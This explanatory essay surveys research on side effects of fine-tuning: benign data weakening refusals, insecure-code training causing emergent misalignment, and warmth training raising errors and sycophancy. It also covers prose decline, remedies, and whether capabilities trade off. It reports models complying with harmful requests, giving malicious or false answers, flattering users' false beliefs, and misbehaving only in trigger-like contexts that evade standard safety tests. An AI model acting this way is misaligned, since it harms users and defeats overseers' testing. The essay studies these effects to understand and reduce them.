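Safety training can weaken a model's reasoning, and fine-tuning for other purposes can also make a model less safe or less accurate. A company may fine-tune a finished chat model to follow instructions in a certain style or to sound friendlier, then find that the model refuses fewer harmful requests or gets more facts wrong, even though nothing in the training data was meant to cause either change.

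### Refusals after training on harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even common, harmless datasets weaken a model's safety, though less than harmful ones do. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this on a larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, which contain general or coding instructions with answers (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Most runs used LoRA and only 1,600 examples. They then gave each model 288 harmful requests and counted how many it complied with.

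The table shows the percentage for four of the models. The ranges cover different datasets and repeated runs.

| Model | Before | After instruction data | After mathematics or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |

Across all eight models, compliance rose by at least 10 points in 81 of the 90 runs on instruction data, but in only three of the 48 runs on mathematics or medicine. Training all the weights did more damage than LoRA, raising the Llama model's compliance to between 53.5% and 84.4%. Compliance also varied by up to 26 points between runs that differed only in their random seed.

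Instruction datasets pair almost every request with a direct answer, and harmful requests often have the same form. A model may therefore learn to start answering whatever the user asks, which it would not learn so readily from math word problems. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on GSM8K, a dataset of such problems, substantially weakened safety in Llama 3.1 8B. Cao and colleagues had found that the same model's refusals survived GSM8K training. Differences in training settings or safety tests might explain the conflicting results.

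The effect on safety also depends on how long training lasts. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four smaller models for five passes through each of five harmless datasets and tested them after every pass. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common again. By the end, the two models with eight billion parameters were about as safe as before, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer, and only a one-billion-parameter Llama model was less safe on average. Cao and colleagues used 1,600 examples, which is at most about a fifth of a pass through any of these datasets, so they may have tested their models when safety was near its worst.

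Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers measure safety. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge classed many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. This error probably doesn't explain the results in the table, because Cao and colleagues labelled incoherent text separately, and for 98.7% of the LoRA models' answers, their two judges agreed on whether the model had complied.

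Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests because the models no longer distinguish these from harmless ones. They fitted probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

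At the last token before the answer, however, the activations for harmful requests had drifted towards those for harmless ones, and they had drifted further in models whose compliance had risen more. In the models with weakened refusals, the original probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token. The models still encoded the distinction between harmful and harmless requests but acted on it less. A probe can only show that the information is present, and a model may not use it.

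### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

The best-known case of an unintended side effect comes from an experiment that Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025 and later published in *Nature*. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

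*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because they produced interesting behaviour, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate for questions of this kind, although the 48 questions were also meant to bring out bad behaviour.

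Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on either dataset showed no broad misalignment in the original tests, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggested that bad intentions are needed to explain slipping insecure code into a stranger's program, but not to explain giving it to a teacher who asks for it.

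In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse, so it doesn't depend on damage to refusal training. Rewarding bad answers with reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model.

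To look for a mechanism, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features. One feature was active in all the misaligned models they examined. In ordinary web text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

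Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas during pretraining. In their account, a model imitating an unpleasant persona is more likely to produce bad code or bad advice, so fine-tuning on such data strengthens that persona and makes its other behaviours more likely too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. Changing the features changes the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the training may also act through other features.

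A small amount of further training reversed most of the effect. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the misalignment had come from training on code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

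Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment can remain after longer retraining too. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared. But when instructions at the start of the conversation asked the model to format its answers as Python strings, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without those instructions. The model had learned to behave differently when the conversation resembled its earlier training.

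The same kind of test changed the result for one of the original controls, in which models were trained on insecure code requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained this way behaved normally on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompts resembled the classroom requests. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

Emergent misalignment is also less common than the early reports might suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code in both of two runs, and three others were in one run. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect, but all 12 models, including the small ones, became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. That result is less surprising, since several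 of the test questions concerned harm and human safety.

### Errors after training a model to sound warm

The third experiment fine-tuned models to sound friendlier, using training data that was neither harmful nor deliberately wrong. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) first reported that these models made more mistakes. The figures here come from the journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

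The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies using SFT. Before and after training, they asked each model questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

Before warmth training, the models' error rates on these tests ranged from 4% to 35%. The training raised the error rate by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The increase was larger when the user added a sad remark or a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

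| What the user added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm users' false beliefs, a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The paper's abstract reports a larger increase in errors, 10 to 30 points, than the averages in the table, but the averages better reflect the typical effect.

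Any fine-tuning on these conversations might have caused the errors, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the warm models' average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

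The warm models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and school mathematics stayed about the same, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The models also refused harmful requests as often as before. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the problem.

It is less certain that warmth itself reduces accuracy. The rewriting instructions asked for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, which is already close to agreeing with the user. The cold style was also more direct, so the two sets of replies differed in more than warmth. Errors also rose when the researchers instructed models to be warm without changing the weights, but the increase was smaller and less consistent. This suggests that the models already associated a warm style with agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on replies that are warm but disagree honestly,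 such as those of skilled therapists. If that worked, it would show that the conflict came from the training examples and that a model can be both kind and accurate.

### Whether theory proves a necessary loss

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse the conflict mathematically. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who compared SFT and RL.) Their developer starts with a safe model, fine-tunes it on a new task and mixes in safety data to protect its earlier behaviour. Training minimises

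$$L_{\mathrm{task}}(\theta)+\lambda L_{\mathrm{safety}}(\theta),$$

where both terms are ordinary SFT losses and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the safety data. The original safety data may be unavailable, so the developer may have to use a substitute.

The analysis assumes that log-probabilities are bounded, that training finds the best possible weights, and that one set of weights can produce the task answers on task prompts and the safe answers on all other safety prompts. These assumptions rule out limited model capacity and imperfect training as causes of the trade-off, leaving only a conflict between the answers in the two datasets.

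The first theorem bounds how far the model's safety loss can exceed the best possible value. The bound shrinks as $\lambda$ grows and as the substitute safety data becomes more similar to the original. It contains a term proportional to $1/\lambda$, so the theorem guarantees nothing without safety data, as in the ordinary fine-tuning that Cao and colleagues studied.

A second theorem concerns the new task. It says that the excess task loss is at most

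$$\lambda\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both datasets}}\hat D(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big).$$

The sum covers only prompts that appear in both the safety data and the task data. Here $\hat D(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in the safety data, $\hat\mu(x)$ is the distribution of answers to it there, and $\mu_f(x)$ is the distribution of answers to it in the task data. If the datasets share no prompts, the limit is zero. Under these assumptions, the developer can add safety data and the model can still learn the task perfectly.

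Overlap can cause a conflict. Suppose both datasets consist of the same single prompt, which the task data pairs with an answer 90% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time, while the safety data reverses those proportions. With $\lambda=1$, the best compromise is to answer half the time. The excess task loss is then about 0.37, while the theorem's upper limit is about 1.76. Some excess loss is unavoidable here because the datasets contradict each other, but the theorem doesn't prove this, since its limit would also hold for a model with no excess task loss.

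Chen and colleagues also analyse a method that uses no safety data but keeps the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original model. The safety loss can then rise by at most $L_s\epsilon$, where $L_s$ limits how steeply that loss changes near the original weights. All four theorems in the paper give upper limits of this kind, so they don't prove that fine-tuning must make the model worse.

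Their experiments with Llama 2 7B fit the theory but don't test refusals. Instead of safety data, they used Orca, a set of general instructions with answers from GPT-4. As they gave this data more weight, the model kept more of its earlier behaviour but learned the new task less well. Code data, which has little in common with Orca, led to the smallest task loss, while Alpaca, which resembles Orca, led to a larger one. When they replaced Orca with other data, GPT-4's answers protected the earlier behaviour better than an older model's answers to the same prompts. Keeping the weights close to their original values also protected it, but limited how much the model could learn.

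### Why narrow training has broad effects, and what the remedies cost

In these cases, a small set of harmless instructions weakened refusals, and a few thousand code examples changed answers about history and medicine. Fine-tuning had a large effect, but developers cannot easily confine such effects to the behaviour they meant to train.

Some evidence suggests that training reaches the broad change more easily than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task. Among the runs that learned the task well, they found none that stayed better aligned elsewhere than other runs that had learned it equally well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier attempts to penalise the unwanted change during training. In one, the penalty no longer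 prevented the change by the second pass through the data, and in the other, training re-created the trait along different internal directions. The paper's own method, which removes the relevant directions, prevented misalignment from returning in a second pass. A narrow solution may therefore exist even if ordinary training tends not to find it.

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy that researchers have tested on many models. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model several times while training it on insecure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last saved version without a significant effect had learned 93% of the coding task on average and 75% in the worst case. Such a version may still be unsafe, though. Under prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

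OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide versions from partway through training, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Early stopping did not work when the task was giving reckless medical advice. On average, misalignment appeared when the models had learned only 38.6% of that task, and no model could keep 90% of its task performance without becoming misaligned.

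Mixing good data into a harmful fine-tuning set reduces misalignment more on standard tests than in other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt also told it to format answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training examples were insecure. The good data had mostly taught the model in which contexts to behave well, so a developer who tested only ordinary conversation would have released it as safe.

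Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, to make the model less likely to generalise from it. This usually prevented misalignment in ordinary use, but similar instructions could bring it back later, sometimes when they had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, called on-policy training, reduced this effect in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then asked it unrelated questions with the original instruction repeated. After on-policy training, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

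Methods that protect refusals directly can reduce what the model learns. SafeLoRA compares a base model with its safety-trained version to find the weight changes associated with safety, then adjusts later updates that depart too far from them. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, it lowered task accuracy on the Llama models and had mixed results on Qwen. The method in *RefusalGuard* preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA during mathematics training. In a harsher test that trained Qwen 2.5 7B on harmful data, the model scored 63.5% on GSM8K with this method and 72.5% with ordinary LoRA.

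## Coding gains and writing complaints: GPT-5.2 and Claude

During 2026, users complained that new versions of ChatGPT and Claude, though better at programming, wrote worse prose than older ones. People at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly agreed that the writing had declined. They gave different reasons, which matter for whether a developer can have good code and good prose in one model.

At a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, released eleven months earlier. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, that its bandwidth was limited, and that "sometimes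 we focus on one thing and neglect another." He hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5. Wilkins's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* cites a reviewer who also said that GPT-5.2 was worse at translation and lost track of details in long documents.

Anthropic released four Opus models in about five months: Opus 4.7 in April 2026, 4.8 in May, 5 in July and 5.5 in September. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) reports that within a week of Opus 5's release, users were complaining that it buried answers in explanation. In September, Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, explained why Opus 4.6 had been the last Claude model to write well. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) summarised the explanation in *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026). Later models had trained more on mathematics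 and code, and also on writing technical explanations for other AI models. A language model can keep far more of a text in working memory than a person can, so an explanation that suits a model is too dense for most people. Kernion compared the result to the speech of a group whose members talk only to one another.

Mowshowitz had already guessed at something similar in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*. He traced the dislike of Opus 5's manner back to Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and speculated that Anthropic had concentrated on training Opus as a subagent, a model that carries out limited tasks for another model.

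### Neglected effort and opposed rewards

Altman describes neglect, which OpenAI could repair by putting more effort into writing. Neglect easily explains why a newly built model writes worse than an older one, because it may never have received the older one's writing training. It explains less well why the prose would change in one particular direction.

Kernion describes rewards that pull in different directions, some for text that helps another model and some for text that helps a person. Suppose Claude can explain a bug fix in a dense version or a plain one. Another model, which has to act on the explanation, rates the dense version 0.9 and the plain one 0.8. A person rates them 0.4 and 0.8. If the person's rating has weight $w$ in the reward and the model's has weight $1-w$, the dense version earns

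$$0.9(1-w)+0.4w=0.9-0.5w,$$

and the plain version earns 0.8 whatever the weight. Training therefore favours the dense version unless $w$ is above 0.2. When a developer adds a lot of training on explanations for other models, the human reader counts for less overall, and the developer has to correct for that deliberately. Kernion's remedy is of this kind: the more a developer trains on mathematics and code, the more it needs to reward concise explanations that people can follow.

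In this example, the other model rates plain writing only 0.1 lower. Stating in the prompt who will read the explanation can remove the conflict, just as a clear prompt can with refusals. The conflict remains when a person and a model will both read the same text, as often happens with a coding agent's report on its work.

Both explanations can be true of the same model. A short-staffed company may neglect the reward that would have kept its model's prose readable.

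### Constructions that make text harder to read

Complaints can't show whether the prose changed or readers got tired of it. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) searched text from 14 models for constructions that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty. The 14 were four Claude models, three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and five small open models. Twelve held long conversations with a simulated user, nine looked for bugs in code repositories and discussed their repairs, and all 14 wrote persuasive essays on topics set for American school students.

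| Construction | Example from a model | Why it can slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Clause without an optional "that" | "leave the job you hate" | Less usual word order, with no word to mark the start of the clause |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | The reader has to reinterpret the word |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use the subject to predict the verb |
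| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The grouping can be ambiguous |
| Related words far apart | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | The reader has to remember the first word until the second |
| Rare word pair | "verified red" | Unexpected words take longer to read |

The researchers first compared the models with people, using film and television subtitles for conversation, StackExchange posts for coding, and high-scoring student essays. All nine large models paired lifeless subjects with verbs for living things more often than people did, and used more rare word combinations. In conversation, most also used more stacked nouns and more clauses without "that", and put related words farther apart. Subtitles are a rough standard for conversation, since film characters seldom give the kind of advice people want from a chatbot.

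For a closer comparison, they translated every sentence into Japanese and back with a translation program. This changes the wording but keeps the meaning roughly the same, so if a construction becomes rarer, the model had probably used it where a more ordinary one would have worked. In text from nearly all the large models, rare word pairs became less common after translation, and verbs made from nouns and inanimate subjects mostly did too. This result would mean little by itself, because translation makes most writing more ordinary, but text from the two Llama models and the Olmo base model changed much less.

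The Olmo models give the best evidence about training, because the Allen Institute for AI has released several versions of Olmo 3 7B. The excess of rare word combinations was smallest in the base model, larger in the version trained to follow instructions, and largest in the version trained to reason, where it matched the excess in the frontier models. Most of the excess in this family therefore appeared during post-training. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible, because the versions differ in more than their mathematics and coding data. A technical fault also caused the reasoning version to run with a different system prompt.

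Clark and colleagues inferred difficulty from the constructions and did not test any readers. Their results still fit opposed rewards better than simple neglect. Too little writing practice might make a model's prose dull, but it doesn't obviously explain why models from several companies would depart from human usage in the same ways. Imitation is another possible reason. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* (2026), the blogger cmart describes Kimi K3 as partly distilled from Claude and finds the same voice in it.

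### Whether a reward for short answers changes grammar

Clark and colleagues propose a cause related to Kernion's. When developers use RL on problems with checkable answers, they reward correct answers whether or not a person can follow them. Long texts also use up limited and expensive context, which creates pressure to pack more information into fewer tokens.

The researchers tested the effect of such pressure on a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B-Instruct. The model had to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had two correct phrasings, and in most cases one was shorter, for example because it left out an optional "that". They trained the model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward.

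Without a KL penalty, every length penalty tested made the model leave out "that" more than 98% of the time in both kinds of sentence where it was optional. People use both forms, and tend to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. When the model was rewarded for correctness alone, with neither penalty, its preference for short forms ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. Adding a KL penalty made the shift towards short forms more gradual but didn't stop it.

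The habit spread to phrases such as "sure that" and "so that", which had not appeared in training. It affected only one of four unrelated constructions, the choice between two forms of the possessive, and only without the KL penalty. A reward for brevity can therefore change a model's grammar unintentionally, but in this experiment the change stayed fairly close to the constructions used in training.

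The training contained no mathematics or code, and the model is much smaller than Claude. The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce this kind of change, but not that one did so at Anthropic or OpenAI. In Ding and colleagues' four-domain experiment, RL on code, mathematics and exam questions barely changed the model's creative writing score, although that score may not have reflected how easy the text was to read.

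### Better prose and better code in Opus 5.5

IT之家 also reports that Kernion was happier with Opus 5.5's writing than with that of any model since Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that it had not surpassed Opus 4.6. Clark and colleagues did not test Opus 4.6, but they also found that Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5. It used the difficult constructions less often in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of those the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

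Graphite, a digital marketing agency, reached a similar result with a different method. For Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), it had ten models write articles from one fixed prompt and compared them with human web articles from before ChatGPT on 9,974 matched topics. One measure, the divergence in word use, is lower when a model and people use individual words at more similar rates. Another scores "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Claude Opus 5 assigned those scores, from 0 to 100, to articles on 1,000 of the topics. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, gives these figures:

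| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Human articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 | – |
| Mannered prose | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 | 6.65 |

From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the divergence fell by 19% and the mannered-prose score by 37%. Em dashes fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words to 0.015, far below the human rate. Gregory Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, suspects that developers test for well-known habits like this one and train them away. Developers can do that without improving the rest of the prose.

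Druck told Franzen that the study was not judging quality, and a model with fewer "tells" does not necessarily write better. Graphite defines a tell as any word or pattern that a model uses at least twice as often as people do, above a minimum frequency. Opus 4.6 had the most tells, with 3,059, compared with 2,666 for Opus 5 and 2,548 for Opus 5.5, yet Kernion said Opus 5.5 had not surpassed Opus 4.6's writing. Many of the tells also changed between versions. The phrase "is genuinely" was 26 times as common in Opus 5 as in Opus 5.5, while "can help you" was eight times as common in the newer model.

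Anthropic improved Claude's prose without giving up coding ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 lists gains over Opus 5 in coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a test in which the models had to cut loading times on every page of a web application. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements and changed how the application behaved.

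A model can therefore code as well as Opus 5 without its hard-to-read prose. Opus 5.5 might have been even better at coding if Anthropic had not also rewarded readable explanations, but only Anthropic could make that comparison.

The newer Claude Fable 5.2 is stronger on the most difficult technical work. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers found it communicates more clearly than earlier Fable models. Mowshowitz still edits with Opus 5.5, however, and calls it "actively better" for that. This is one writer's preference, but it suggests that the best model for technical work isn't necessarily the best for prose.

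### Whether later GPT models recovered

The evidence on Altman's promise is mixed. In Graphite's comparison, GPT-6 Astra's word use diverged more from that of human writers than GPT-5.6 Sol's did (0.109 versus 0.101), and about twice as much as Opus 5.5's. But Astra was closer to human writers than Opus 5.5 was on mannered prose. All three GPT-5.6 models that Clark and colleagues tested used more inanimate subjects and rare word combinations than people do.

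Readers may care more about flourishes than about word frequencies. In August 2026, cmart found that GPT-5 wrote more normally than Claude and concluded that Claude's voice was at least partly a deliberate choice by Anthropic. Clark and colleagues did not test GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.2, and Graphite did not measure quality, so it is still unclear whether any later GPT model is the better writer Altman hoped for.

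### What complaints can't reveal about training

A model's answers can get worse without any change to its weights. In spring 2026, users reported that Claude's responses had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced those reports to three changes in its products: a new default for how much the model reasons, a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning, and a system prompt meant to make it less wordy. Developers who used Claude directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April, four days after it released Opus 4.7, so complaints from that month may reflect both the new model and the product changes.

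Taste is also hard to turn into a score. After a Hacker News user called Opus 5.5 condescending, micjm (2026) published *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model*, which used the final messages from about 3,000 contests between AI agents. With the agents' names removed, an automatic classifier picked the more condescending message in each pair, and Opus 5.5 ranked as the most condescending of 12 models. But models with higher condescension scores also tended to rank higher with the people who voted on the contests (correlation 0.57).

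micjm thinks this link is real. With only 12 models and a p-value of 0.052, it could still be chance, and people may have voted for the better work in spite of its tone. If voters do reward the tone, a developer who trains on such votes will get more of the very thing that other readers complain about.

Outsiders also can't train GPT or Claude with and without the coding data and ask people to compare the prose. Clark and colleagues say they would ideally have studied frontier models during post-training, but had to rely on finished models and a small substitute.

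## Do trade-offs mean that progress has levelled off?

After Altman admitted that OpenAI had neglected GPT-5.2's writing, Wilkins asked whether frontier models can keep improving at everything or whether gains in one domain will start to make them worse in others. Wilkins connected this with a wider impression that language models are reaching a plateau, but only raised the possibility without arguing for it.

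A full argument for a plateau would go roughly as follows. Because a model's abilities share weights and developers have limited resources, each gain comes with a loss elsewhere. Developers mostly publish the tests on which a new model did better, so the losses go unnoticed until users complain. A new release therefore moves ability from one domain to another without adding to the total.

If this is right, scores in some domains should fall as others rise, and models that are unusually good at one thing should be worse at others. Suppose developers could only divide a fixed total among $n$ abilities, each varying by the same amount across models. The average correlation between pairs of abilities would then be

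$$\bar\rho=-\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

That is −1 for two abilities, but only about −0.09 for twelve. With many abilities, the argument implies correlations only slightly below zero, so a lack of strongly negative ones wouldn't refute it, but strongly positive ones would be hard to reconcile with it.

### One general factor across benchmarks

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman called the common factor *g*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that "general intelligence" in this literature refers to the correlations between abilities, not just the number of abilities someone has. The same statistics work for language models if each model counts as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

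Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked models on 17 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Rankings correlated about as strongly between categories, such as mathematics and coding, as within them. The two medians were 0.68 and 0.79, but Epoch AI's page is inconsistent about which is which.

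Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the factors behind this agreement with principal component analysis. If $x_j$ is a model's score on benchmark $j$, the method first looks for the weights $w_j$ that make the weighted total vary as much as possible from model to model:

$$\max_{\|w\|=1}\ \operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_j w_jx_j\Big).$$

It then repeats the search using only weights perpendicular to those already found. The first component accounted for about half the variation in scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to a measure of general capability.

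The second component was much smaller, and barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights to two vision tests and the hardest set of mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, so a colleague of the analyst named the component "Claudiness".

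The negative weights are partly a result of the arithmetic, so they don't by themselves show a trade-off between agentic work and mathematics. The first component has only positive weights, and the second must be perpendicular to it, so the second would have both positive and negative weights even if training had never traded mathematical ability for another. The second component does show that, among models of similar general capability, Claude models tended to be relatively strong at agentic tasks and relatively weak at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores from those of similar cases, which could make the data look tidier than they are.

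Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a general factor. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want every ability and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. Neither explanation implies a plateau, since even in the contingent case progress continues for as long as developers can afford it.

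### Why models can improve together and still make trade-offs

Positive correlations across models don't rule out trade-offs within a model. Suppose a model's scores in mathematics and writing are

$$A=G+T,\qquad B=G-T,$$

where $G$ is its general level, which depends on such things as size and computing power, and $T$ is how far its developer favoured mathematics. Every point that $T$ adds to mathematics comes out of writing, so the trade-off is total. If $G$ and $T$ vary independently, the correlation between the two scores is

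$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_G^2-\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_T^2},$$

where $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_T$ are their standard deviations across models. If general level varies three times as much as emphasis does, the correlation is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. That is higher than Epoch AI's median, in a world where each developer pays in full for every choice of emphasis.

A wide range of release dates increases $\sigma_G$. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Epoch AI warns that such a wide range raises correlations. A plateau that began six months ago would hardly show in such data.

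The correlations therefore contradict the claim that developers have only moved ability from one task to another, since $G$ would then not vary. They provide little evidence about whether a particular round of training makes a model worse at other tasks. Finding that out requires training a model on one task and testing it on others.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with two Qwen 2.5 models, which have three and seven billion parameters. They used RL to train a copy of each in one of five environments, then tested the copy in all five. The environments were a simulated web shop, a search engine, a game about crafting items, household chores described in text, and a grid world in which an agent follows instructions. The table gives the change in points in the training environment and the average change in the other four.

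| Trained on | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Search | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household chores | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Grid world | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

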